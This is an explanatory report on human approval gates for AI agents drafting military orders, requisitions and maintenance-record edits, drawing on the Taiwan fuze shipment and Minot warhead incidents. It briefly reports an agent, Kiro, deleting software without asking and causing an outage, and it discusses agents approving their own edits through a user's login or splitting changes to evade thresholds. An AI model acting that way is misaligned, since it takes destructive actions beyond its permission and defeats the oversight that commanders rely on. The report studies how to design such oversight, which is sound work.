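# Human approval of military orders, requisitions and logistics records drafted by AI agents

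## AI agents in military staff and supply work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a stock database, so that it can send messages, change records and work through several steps of a task by itself. Without tools, a language model only produces text, and the person who prompted it decides what to do with it. The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, has offered agent software to its whole workforce of three million, and military staffs use it to draft orders, estimates and reports. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, which stops an agent's proposed action from taking effect until a named person approves it. How much safety a gate provides depends a good deal on what happens after approval, which differs between an order, a request for spare parts and a change to a maintenance record.

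An AI agent is drafting if its output stays in a document until somebody sends it, and executing if its output changes something outside the document, such as by sending a message, updating a database or placing an order with a supplier. The same model can do either, depending on the permissions of the account it works through. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), popular agents at the Pentagon draft after-action reports and staff estimates (formal assessments of what an operation will require). Users are expected to review the text before submitting it, but they can submit it without doing so. The same article describes an agent that executed changes itself. Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent, reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start over, which it could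 do without asking anyone, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

### Orders

Commanders use orders to tell subordinate units what to do, where and by when. The Army's full version is the operation order. A warning order goes out beforehand so that units can start preparing, and a shorter fragmentary order makes changes to the operation order afterwards.

Three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, described for the Modern War Institute at West Point how AI entered this process during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while an transcription tool recorded his words as text. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The section chiefs then checked the AI tools' output. Over the planning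 cycle, the staff found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. People still signed orders, authorized fires and accepted risk. The captains credit training and discipline for catching the errors, but they don't say how many the staff missed, and the people who did the checking would have had little way of knowing.

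Battalions plan from a signed brigade order and pass their own orders down. Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, told reporters that AI let the brigade issue a warning order in under half an hour (the captains put it at within an hour). In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), he also said the battalions used the time they gained to put in every planned obstacle, rehearse, and then add more. A battalion staff that sees two phase lines in the wrong sequence can ask the brigade about them, or it can copy the mistake into its own order. The captains warn that any one of the errors they found could have led to fratricide or a missed linkup.

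Moore (2026) reported in *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge* that the division's logistics section uses AI for first drafts of operation orders, saving roughly five days of preparation. An operations officer there called it "irresponsible" to assume that everything the systems generate is accurate enough.

### Requisitions

A requisition is a formal request for supplies that commits stock, transport or money. An Army unit normally enters it in the Global Combat Support System–Army, the service's software for supply and maintenance. If a depot holds the item, the request becomes an instruction to pick, pack and ship it; otherwise, someone has to buy the item.

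The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages nine supply chains for the armed forces, does much of the military's buying and storing. Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in November 2025 that the agency handled about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. His next aim was to keep orders in the automated flow "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it" (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). At one minute per order, reading all 10,000 would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

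The human in Roberts's remark repairs orders that the software could not complete, which is a different job from approving the ones it could. An order for 400 parts when the unit needed 40 may have every field filled in properly, in which case it would not be flagged for repair.

A unit can recover from some mistakes of this sort if it notices them in time. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts described a portal where customers can check the status of an order or cancel it.

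### Logistics records

A logistics record is an official entry on what a unit holds, where it is, what condition it is in or what is owed. An edit to a record takes effect when the system saves it. The edit doesn't move anything itself, but it can affect what is done by whoever consults the entry next, which may be a planner, a mechanic or another program. Because an edit isn't sent to anyone the way an order is sent to a battalion, no one is in a natural position to object to it.

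A false record of stock or use can also distort the forecasts that the Defense Logistics Agency uses to buy ahead of need, and then the purchases themselves. In *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), the agency's vice director, Brad Bunn, explained that better forecasts let it give industry better signals about what to make. The agency is also combining its data in a single cloud environment, so that an employee can see stock in any warehouse, down to the bin, on one screen. Maj. Gen. Stephanie Howard said in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) that until now employees had to go into different systems for that. One screen is more convenient, but it may also remove an accidental safeguard, because a mismatch between two systems can at least alert someone to a problem.

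### Agents on GenAI.mil and in the Army's personnel command

GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on September 22, 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 used generative AI at all before the current administration, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). His 1.7 million figure was probably out of date. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total on July 2, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within a day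 of Harper's article, gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for all users to date.

Agents came to the platform in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets personnel build an agent from a plain-language description of its task. Breaking Defense reported that by mid-April personnel had built over 103,000 agents, and users had run them in about 1.1 million sessions. That averages under eleven sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, a large share of the 103,000 must have been used very little, so the session count better indicates how much work agents do.

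The work is mostly modest. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), Google's vice president for federal business, lists meeting read-aheads, award submissions and checklists for large projects. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes uses "from logistics to strategy," but its examples are also modest: after-action reports, memos and tools for analyzing financial data. No agent in these examples places a requisition or changes a readiness record. The platform's agents are authorized at Impact Level 5, a security standard that permits sensitive but unclassified work, and Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

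Staff cuts push people toward AI tools. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said in April 2026 that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program and that those who remained were under pressure to use GenAI.mil. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), he described a short-handed team that used the platform to write a report to Congress and called it their best in five years. The same departures leave fewer people who know the subject well enough to check an agent's drafts. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students and several AI agents.

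The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 favors speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects." One of them, Enterprise Agents, is to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents in the department's administrative work. Another, Agent Network, applies agents to battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Hegseth ordered monthly reporting on how fast the projects deploy, and provided for a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." The memorandum has metrics for usage, speed and mission impact but none for errors that human reviewers catch, and it has no rule on which agent actions need a signature.

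The next area for AI agents is personnel administration. In August 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that the department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its autonomous agents for work with sensitive information, again at Impact Level 5. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) relies on the company's own statement. The security authorization covers what data the agents may handle, but not which personnel actions they may complete without a person.

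### Bots that follow rules and agents that use language models

Konkel reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (September 2026) that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at the agency. Ten months earlier Molinaro, writing for the agency, had also counted nearly 200 automations, but described them as robotic process automation, an older technology that doesn't use a language model. A developer writes out a clerical procedure as fixed steps, such as opening a record, copying a field and sending a notice, and the bot repeats them.

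Skelton (2026), in *Bot boost*, describes how one of the agency's branches builds its bots. Employees interview the people who do a task, map the process and often tidy it up first, then test the bot under good and bad conditions before it goes live. During the period covered by the team's award, its bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours. They notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and complete remaining tasks after a contract award. Software has therefore been editing official supply records in bulk for some time, without AI agents in the sense used here.

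Such a bot does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so a good test before launch stays informative until the procedure or the data changes. Its typical failure is applying a wrong rule to every record it processes. Molinaro says some of the bots run "without human error," which is fair for typing mistakes, but people can still make errors when they write the rules. A language-model agent works out its next step from its instructions and the text it is given. It can handle requests that no developer foresaw, but it can also get them wrong in unexpected ways. The captains at Fort Polk used the term "hidden confidence" for output that is polished and correctly formatted but false.

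Konkel's 200 bots are probably the same as Molinaro's, since the count matches and the agency's officials spoke of language-model agents through most of 2026 largely as something still to come. Roberts said in March that there "is going to be" a digital employee, and in August Howard described agents that flag items in the background as a step beyond the single screen. *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that in February Roberts distinguished AI from automation, described AI systems as not yet completely trustworthy, and wanted AI to support decisions, not make them.

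However, the agency planned to expand its automations by 20 percent a year, which would have brought the total to well over 200 by September. Either the growth stalled, someone repeated an old number, or the two counts cover different things. Until the agency publishes what the bots run on, the safest reading is that it has nearly 200 automations, of which an unknown number use a language model. This ambiguity matters because a supply system that lets predictable software act without a signature may keep doing so after someone replaces the software with an agent, since the system treats both as accounts with permission to write.

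### An invented example: one brigade, three actions

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent supports the staff of an armored brigade with 100 vehicles. The agent drafts a fragmentary order to reroute a fuel convoy, requisitions 40 track assemblies, and changes the status of 12 vehicles in the maintenance record from "not mission capable" to "mission capable."

If the order takes effect, the convoy commander and the units waiting for fuel receive it, and the trucks take a different road. Several people read the new route before anyone drives it, and any of them can radio back that the bridge is out. The requisition goes into the supply system, where it ties up stock and transport or starts a purchase. Other brigades that need track may wait longer, and the unit can cancel until the shipment is too far along. The record edit raises the brigade's reported availability by 12 percentage points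 as soon as the system saves it, without any repair work. If those 12 vehicles were waiting for new track, the edit also erases the evidence that the brigade needed the 40 assemblies. The error may go unnoticed until a commander assigns the vehicles to a mission and the crews report that the vehicles cannot move.

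## What an approval is and when it counts

An edit that marks 12 broken vehicles as ready does damage once the system saves it, so a safeguard has to stop it before then. An approval gate does this only if the agent cannot make the change without the named person's approval. Instructing the agent to ask first is not a gate if its account can still write to the maintenance record, because the agent may misread the instructions or lose track of them during a long task. An approval also has to cover particular actions, so that a maintenance officer's approval of 12 changes doesn't let the agent add a thirteenth.

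### Arrangements that resemble a gate

Suppose the agent proposes the edit at 9:00 on Monday. Under notification, the record changes at 9:00 and the maintenance officer gets a message about it. Acknowledgement adds a button for confirming she has read the message, but the 12 vehicles count as ready whether she presses it or not. With a veto window, the change waits until, say, 10:00 and then takes effect unless she has objected. Under later audit, the record changes at 9:00, and on Friday an inspector compares a sample of the week's edits with the actual vehicles. Under standing authority, the brigade has decided beforehand that the agent may mark a vehicle ready whenever a mechanic has closed the repair job, and nobody looks at the individual edit. With a gate, the record doesn't change until the officer approves the edit.

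You can tell a gate from a veto window by what happens when the officer is away from her desk. A gate blocks the edit, while a veto window lets it through, even though both can show her the same message and the same button for refusing. But if mechanics really did repair the 12 vehicles, an unanswered request at a gate keeps them off the list of vehicles the commander can use.

"Human in the loop" can describe several of these arrangements. Official language is also broad. US policy on military AI calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," as Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, and a staff could reasonably claim to meet that standard with a gate, a veto window or a carefully written standing authority.

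### Rubber-stamping

A reviewer is rubber-stamping if she approves sound and faulty drafts at the same rate, however much effort she puts in. Someone who reads every line but has no way to tell a repaired vehicle from a broken one is rubber-stamping just as much as someone who clicks without looking.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving drafts without checking them, because it may only mean that most drafts are good. If an agent proposes 1,000 edits and 20 are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 980, or 98 percent, which is only two percentage points below a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who rejects 20 edits at random also approves 98 percent, but on average catches fewer than one of the faulty ones.

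Let *f* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *s* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer approves, and *m* the share of faulty drafts that she approves. Her approval rate is (1 − *f*)*s* + *fm*, and rubber-stamping means *s* = *m*. When faults are rare, *fm* is tiny, so you can learn almost nothing about *m* from the approval rate. To estimate *m*, somebody has to know which drafts were faulty.

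### The argument for a gate

The claim that a gate prevents harm rests on five premises:

1. The reviewer sees what will change.
2. She can judge it independently of the agent.
3. She has time to do so.
4. She pays attention.
5. She is free to refuse.

If all five conditions hold and the reviewer knows her job, she should refuse a faulty draft, and the gate then keeps it from taking effect. If any condition fails, we can no longer conclude that a faulty draft will be stopped.

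The brigade's edit can get through in five ways. The approval screen may read "update 12 maintenance entries" and leave out the old and new status. The screen may show both, but the only evidence that anyone repaired the vehicles is a summary the agent wrote. The officer may have the mechanics' own notes but only two minutes until the readiness report is due. She may have the notes and a free afternoon, but approve out of habit because the previous 60 requests were fine (approval fatigue) or because the software is usually right (automation bias). Or she may know the vehicles are broken, but approve the edit because her commander has promised a higher availability figure and doesn't want to hear that they are broken.

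If each of the five premises held for 90 percent of approvals, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59 percent. The failures probably cluster, since a hurried reviewer is also likely to be inattentive. Clustering would raise the 59 percent figure, but never above 90 percent.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a reviewer can keep her formal authority while gradually losing what she needs to use it. An AI system that ranks and filters information before she sees it narrows what she can judge for herself, and a faster pace of operations leaves her less time to question what she is shown. Kahn argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add risk. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for instance, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Both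 pieces are short essays that give reasons to expect reviewers to fail but don't measure how often they do.

Requiring approval may still do some good when a premise fails. The wait gives a mechanic a chance to phone in, and people may set up an agent more carefully if they know a colleague will see its drafts. But these benefits come from the delay and the prospect of being seen, so a staff that relies on them should not count the signature as an inspection.

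A signature also has uses that don't depend on the approver catching errors. It records who had authority over an action and when they used it. It lets a battalion tell a brigade's order from a draft forwarded too early. After a mistake, investigators know whom to ask, and they can find out what that person saw if the system kept a copy. The signature serves these purposes equally well whether the officer approved the 12-vehicle edit unread or went to the motor pool to check first, but anyone who relies on the record later can't tell from the signature which happened.

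Two cases from before AI agents show how the premises fail in practice. Both are well documented because they badly embarrassed the Air Force, so they can't show how often such checks work. But both happened in nuclear work, where the rules were stricter than for ordinary stores.

### Missile parts in place of helicopter batteries

On August 1, 2006, a Defense Logistics Agency depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah began shipping four classified fuze assemblies for the nuclear warheads of Minuteman III missiles to Taiwan. Its staff believed the containers held four helicopter batteries. The assemblies contained no explosives or nuclear material, but Taiwan's military held them for about 17 months. Adm. Kirkland Donald reconstructed the error for the defense secretary in *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008).

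The assemblies had come to Hill in March 2005 from a missile base in Wyoming. 6abc reported, citing the Air Force secretary, that they apparently ended up in an unclassified part of the warehouse. The agency's rules required receiving staff to open any container that lacked the standard stock-number marking and identify the contents, but the contractor's staff at Hill didn't open the assemblies' containers. Classified shipments also required advance notice and a signed receipt returned to the sender. Donald's team found that the depot's file of advance notices was in no usable order and still contained notices for shipments that had already arrived.

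Labels were also unreliable. Staff reused containers without removing old markings, and some containers had a packaging number in nearly the same format as a stock number. In a missile maintenance shop on the same base, the investigators found a part inside a container tagged "EMPTY."

Taiwan's requisition, which reached the depot on June 16, 2006, correctly asked for four batteries, but the depot's records listed the four assemblies as batteries. A reviewer asked to approve the shipment at this point would have seen an order for four batteries and a proposal to ship four batteries. Even if she had all day, read every field and was free to refuse, she would still have approved it, because she could not have judged the shipment independently of the record without opening a box.

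Donald's main finding supports this. He blamed the Air Force and the agency for relying solely on supply-system procedures, and for not following them. They had no separate tracking system that could have exposed the false entry. The Air Force did have one into the 1990s, when a dedicated organization in San Antonio ran its own warehouses and its own database of nuclear-related parts, with serial numbers. The Air Force then moved the fuze assemblies into the general supply system, which handles large quantities of mostly low-value goods and where mistakes happen, as Defense Secretary Robert Gates acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008).

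A later check flagged the error in a discrepancy report about the shipment, which the agency received in January 2007. The Army command that handled the sale didn't follow up until June, and the agency didn't resolve the report until March 2008. In the meantime, the agency authorized disposal of the items without first establishing what they were. The reviewer had a written warning that the record was wrong and could presumably have asked for a photograph or a serial number, so the cause looks more like inattention than a lack of means to check.

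The depot's contractor advertised one classified shipping error per 180,000 transactions, based on a count of valid discrepancy reports from customers. Auditors had found that Air Force bases failed to file such reports 61 percent of the time when they should have, and Donald considered the metric suspect. If the same share of reports on classified shipments went unfiled, the true rate would be nearer one in 70,000, before counting any errors that nobody noticed. Donald's team found another fuze assembly in unclassified storage, under the stock number of a different battery, so a second investigation team might well have found more unnoticed errors.

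### Six warheads flown from Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. A B-52 bomber carried the missiles under its wings on two pylons, which are racks that held six missiles each. Staff at Minot changed the movement plan to swap one pylon for another whose missiles had parts closer to expiry, but the documents for daily work still listed the original pylon. Nobody had removed that pylon's six warheads, and the bomber flew it to Louisiana on August 30.

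The checks in the table come from the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), Maj. Gen. Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) on the Air Force's own inquiry, and the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The last column is an interpretation, since the investigators did not sort the failures by premise.

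| Check | What happened | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Squadron officers approve the weekly schedule | They signed after seeing summary slides | Seeing the change |
| Storage crew checks every missile before other work starts | The crew did not check properly, and the trailer hookup had already begun | Attention, and time the crews gave up |
| Tow crew checks the payloads | The crew skipped it | Attention |
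| Munitions office confirms the pylon's status before permitting the move | The office gave permission without confirming | Attention |
| Crew chief checks the payloads before accepting the load | The crew chief skipped it | Attention |
| Navigator checks all 12 missiles | He checked one, on the pylon without warheads | Attention |
| Aircraft commander confirms the navigator's check | The commander did not confirm it | Attention |

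The munitions office's permission comes closest to an approval gate as defined here, because the tow crew had to request it before moving anything. According to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a report from the military's news service, DVIDS, the office could have looked the pylon up in a database. The database was independent of the schedule, but the office didn't use it.

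The weekly schedule is the nearest parallel to a document drafted by an agent. Each Thursday the squadron's operations officer and a representative of each section signed its cover sheet. Raaberg found that nobody at the meeting went through the whole schedule, including the detailed list of jobs. Reading the list might not have been enough. It would have given a real pylon's number in the right format, so a reader would have had to compare it with the movement plan to see that it was the wrong pylon. The schedule that the wing commander approved had the same number, and the tow crews fetched that pylon. By then the approvals made the mistake harder to notice, because everyone further along had an approved schedule to rely on.

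"Attention" in the table covers several different problems. The Defense Science Board talked to other crews and found that some did not take "verify" in their checklists to mean a physical check. A missile with a warhead looks the same from outside as one without. Crews had once marked the harmless pylons with placards and orange cones, but at Minot they had come to use only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon. People also believed the job involved no live weapons, although the same checklist applied either way.

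Most of them had plenty of time. Loading the aircraft took about seven hours, according to U.S. Air Force briefing slides, and the aircrew arrived nearly two hours before takeoff. The exception was the storage building, where a proper first check takes about 45 minutes. To save time, crews there had fallen into the habit of connecting the trailer while the check was still going on.

The checks gave less protection than their number suggests. If four crews each catch 90 percent of errors independently, only one error in 10,000 gets through, but if the last three assume that the first has done its job, one in ten does. Raaberg describes a munitions squadron in which people trusted each other and never verified the information they received. At the hearing, he estimated that about 25 people had failed in some duty. At least one other safeguard had disappeared largely unnoticed. The Defense Science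 Board's description of the procedure includes a check of each missile by the loading crew, but *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) found that somebody had removed that step from the loading checklist within the previous ten years.

According to Sen. Carl Levin's summary at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, which an Air Force general called "pretty accurate," one man, a deputy maintenance chief, did notice that the pylon had the wrong number. He didn't tell his supervisor or ask anyone to check the payload. Nobody at the open session explained why. He may have been reluctant to hold up the job, or he may have thought the mismatch was a clerical error, and only the first would count as a lack of freedom to refuse.

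Bomber crews used to sign a custody document each time the weapons changed hands, after physically checking the serial numbers. The Air Force dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles, and the Defense Science Board recommended bringing it back for bombers. This kind of signature makes inattention harder than a cover sheet does, because the signer needs a number that is on the missile. A crew in a hurry can still copy the number from the previous form.

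A crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads that evening when it followed the procedure and checked the payloads before towing the missiles to storage. The Air Force's slides show that people identified the mistake and established security within 13 minutes after unloading ended.

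## Which orders, requisitions and record edits need a signature

A check at every handover can be justified for nuclear weapons, but not for most staff work. A brigade that required a signature on everything its agent drafted would soon lose the time it had saved on drafting, so it has to decide which actions need one. Five tests help: how large the loss from an error would be, whether anyone can undo the action, how many units or records it affects, how long an error would stay hidden, and whether a rule requires a person to decide. The table applies the first four tests to the invented brigade's three actions.

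| Test | Rerouting the fuel convoy | Requisitioning 40 track assemblies | Marking 12 vehicles ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the draft is wrong | Trucks meet a broken bridge and units run short of fuel | The Army ships or buys track that the brigade doesn't need | A commander plans a mission around vehicles that can't move |
| Undoing it | By radio, until the trucks are too far along | By cancelling, until the depot ships | Seconds for the entry, much longer for plans that rely on it |
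| Reach | One convoy and the units it supplies | Other brigades that need track | Everyone who uses the availability figure |
| Time until discovery | Hours | Days or weeks | Until the crews report, possibly weeks |

If a rule reserves a decision for the commander, the staff needs the commander's signature even if the draft is harmless.

### Edits that later decisions rely on

Correcting the record doesn't undo the decisions people made while it was wrong, so the edit may not be the safest of the three actions, even though a clerk can change the 12 vehicles back to "not mission capable" in a few seconds. Suppose two planners a day each base a decision on the availability figure, and nobody finds the error for ten days. Someone then has to find and reconsider twenty decisions, probably without a list of who looked at the figure.

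The false stock entry for the missile fuzes at Hill did no visible harm for more than a year, until a correct order for batteries arrived. Delay also makes a stock discrepancy harder to research and conclusive findings less likely, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Physical Inventory Control* (2024), a chapter of the military's supply manual.

Some edits need less scrutiny because little depends on them, such as a correction to the spelling of a supplier's street. A staff can sort its records by which people and systems read each field. Condition, quantity and location will usually have the most readers. The staff should also consider the total change across a batch of edits, because an agent can split a large change into small ones.

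Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, argues in *Agentic Warfare* that planning, logistics and battle management can take on more machine support sooner, while lethal or escalatory functions need more human judgment. A strike deserves more scrutiny than a request for spare parts, but sorting by type of work would class the 12-vehicle edit as logistics even if a commander's decision to attack depended on it.

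### The cost rule

The tests can point in different directions, and a sum helps to weigh them. A gate pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *w* + *f*

*p* is the chance that the draft is wrong, *c* is the catch rate (the share of faulty drafts that reviewers refuse or correct), and *L* is the loss prevented each time they catch one. The right side adds the average losses per draft from review (*r*), delay (*w*), and refusing sound drafts (*f*), which someone then has to defend or redo.

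*L* covers only losses that would have happened without the gate. If the convoy commander would have spotted the broken bridge anyway, the gate prevents no loss. The tests for size, reach, reversibility and discovery time all enter the calculation through *L*. If the reviewer approves everything, *c* is zero and the gate isn't worth having, however large *L* is.

All the figures in this table are invented.

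| Action | *p* | *c* | *L* | Benefit | *r* | *w* | *f* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting the convoy | 5% | 60% | $20,000 | $600 | $20 | $150 | $30 | $200 |
| Requisitioning track | 2% | 50% | $8,000 | $80 | $15 | $40 | $10 | $65 |
| Marking 12 vehicles ready | 3% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,500 | $200 | $100 | $25 | $325 |

Requiring a signature on the order returns three times what it costs, provided the convoy can wait. If the units are nearly out of fuel and the delay costs $700 instead of $150, the total cost rises to $750, which is more than the benefit.

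The benefit of requiring a signature on the requisition barely exceeds its cost. If the unit notices half of its wrong requests in time to cancel them, *L* drops to $4,000 and the benefit drops to $40, which is less than the cost.

The value of reviewing the record edit depends almost entirely on what the staff includes in *L*. If they count only the $50 it might take to correct the entry, the benefit is 75 cents. The $100,000 in the table also includes the consequences of a commander relying on the vehicles. The review is expensive because the officer walks to the motor pool to inspect them. She could review the edit at her desk for $5, plus $15 for delay and wrongly refused drafts, but her catch rate might fall to 5 percent. The desk review would still have a net benefit of $130, compared with $1,175 for the walk, so a staff that makes review as cheap as possible can end up with a much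 worse gate.

A positive result means only that requiring a signature is better than having no check. A weekly audit might be better still if the errors can safely be left uncorrected until then.

### Where the sum is weak

Staffs don't know *p* very well. To estimate a fault rate of about 2 percent to within half a percentage point, someone would have to check roughly 3,000 drafts against the truth. The model might change before they finished, and a new model can have a different fault rate. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Hegseth's January memorandum calls for deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release.

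The best a staff can do is try a range of values for *p*. With the other numbers fixed, the requisition gate breaks even when *p* is about 1.6 percent, so the decision depends on a value the brigade doesn't know. The record edit gate breaks even at about 0.65 percent, so the brigade could overestimate *p* by a factor of four and still be right to keep that gate.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, part of the annual defense policy bill, would set up a program to report AI incidents, including those that could have caused significant harm but didn't. These reports could help by counting faults, but to calculate *p*, a staff also needs to know how many drafts were sound.

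Rare losses are a worse problem, because they can dominate *L*. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 wrong readiness edits cost $50,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is about $100,000, and half of it comes from an event that the brigade has probably never seen. A staff that works only from its own history will therefore set *L* too low. But if it assumes that every edit could cause a catastrophe, it can justify a gate on anything, and the added requests will take attention from the ones that matter. There is also no agreed way to combine deaths and freight charges in the same sum.

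Some signatures also exist to exercise authority. Subordinate units owe obedience to the commander, not to the drafter of the order. Even if an AI agent never made a mistake, someone with the right to commit the battalion would still have to commit it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a similar proposal in the Senate's version of the defense bill, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would apply regardless of the AI's error rate.

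This objection seems right, so a staff should ask which decisions are reserved before it does any arithmetic. The arithmetic is still useful afterwards. If the commander has to sign the order anyway, some of the delay is unavoidable, and the staff can ask whether another ten minutes of checking would catch enough errors to justify the extra wait.

### Who signs orders and requisitions

Under the standard order format in FM 5-0, the Army's field manual on planning, the commander or an authorized representative signs the original. A representative adds "For the Commander." If the commander doesn't sign, a named staff officer authenticates the order. An agent can therefore write every paragraph of a brigade order, but the battalions should still be able to see on whose authority it was issued.

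An Army commander uses a delegation form, DA Form 1687, to name the people who may request and receive supplies. The form doesn't list quantities, so by itself it doesn't distinguish a request for 40 track assemblies from one for 400. An agent working through a supply clerk's account has in practice whatever authority the system gives the clerk, whether or not the commander had an agent in mind when signing the form.

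### Stock adjustments and their thresholds

The supply manual has much more detailed rules for changing stock records. They cover the military's wholesale supply system, which includes the depots but not a brigade's maintenance records. Under these rules, how much attention a discrepancy gets depends on its value and the kind of item.

If warehouse staff can't find an item that the record lists, they reverse the issue and reduce the recorded balance to zero. They must then make a spot count if the item is classified or sensitive, if it is pilferable (easy to steal and resell) and the discrepancy exceeds $100, or if it is an ordinary item and the discrepancy exceeds $5,000. They may count before processing the denial only if this doesn't delay the customer's order beyond its time limit. Under the cost rule, a large *w* takes priority over an earlier check.

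An unexplained discrepancy may go to security officials, who look for fraud, waste or abuse. The Defense Logistics Agency requires this for classified and sensitive items whatever their value, and for pilferable items if the adjustment exceeds $2,500. Where two record systems disagree, mandatory research into the cause must finish within 45 days after someone posts the adjustment. Because this audit follows the change, planners may have used the new balance for six weeks by the time it ends.

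The manual also generally gives staff two years to reverse an adjustment that rested on wrong or incomplete information. They can reverse older adjustments if they can identify the specific transaction that someone failed to post or posted incorrectly. They may not reverse an adjustment merely because an earlier one was in the opposite direction.

Some record edits do need approval before they are made, but in narrower cases. Contractors that manage stock for the Air Force must get the program office's approval before they adjust an unresolved mismatch, if their contract requires it. *Documenting Necessary Inventory Adjustments to Stock*, part of a Navy training manual, describes a rule for losses that call for a formal survey, meaning an investigation into possible misconduct or negligence. Staff enter the adjustment in the stock record only after the responsible officials approve the survey.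 The table of contents of the Department of War Comptroller's financial rules also separates inventory losses that meet the criteria for an investigation from those that don't.

Dollar thresholds suit warehouses, where the main worries are theft and waste. They would do little to flag the brigade's edit, because marking a vehicle ready doesn't change the number of vehicles or their price. A threshold for readiness records would have to use another measure, such as the number of vehicles edited or the change in the unit's reported availability.

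A reviewer also can't assume that the existing record is right. The manual's accuracy goal is 99 percent for items that cost more than $1,000 each and 95 percent for most other general supplies, and some of those other categories allow a margin of error in the count. Even in a warehouse that meets these goals, the record a reviewer uses to check an agent's proposal may be wrong as often as one time in twenty.

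### Separation of duties

In addition to signatures, the manual requires supply organizations to have different people receive stock, post transactions and issue stock, so that no one person can compromise the accuracy of the records. Staff who count stock must do so without access to the recorded quantity. If a site is too small for this, it can use closer supervision or two-person counting teams.

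An agent can undo this division without anyone intending it. Permission to read receipts, post them and prepare shipments may each look reasonable, but together they give one account a combination of powers that no one person may hold under the manual. Splitting the work among three agents limits what a single compromised account can do, but it helps less against mistakes. If all three run on the same model and work from the same misleading document, they may well misread it in the same way.

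Approval also needs an account that the agent can't use. If the agent can act through the maintenance officer's login, it can approve its own edit, and the system will record the approval as a human signature.

Blind counting may be a better check than asking the officer whether the agent's figure looks right. A mechanic who hasn't seen the proposed edit could report which of the 12 vehicles run, and the system could compare that list with the agent's. This takes more work than a click, but the mechanic can't simply agree with the agent. The brigade might reserve it for edits that change a readiness figure by more than a few percentage points.

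### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is often cited in discussions of human control of military AI, but it doesn't settle who must approve the drafts of an agent that reroutes a fuel convoy or requisitions track, because such an agent isn't a weapon system. The directive's 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely.

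The directive also has not required a person to approve each use of a weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington research institute's analysis of the original 2012 version, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. Instead, senior officials had to approve each type of autonomous weapon before the military built or fielded it, unless the weapon qualified for an exemption.

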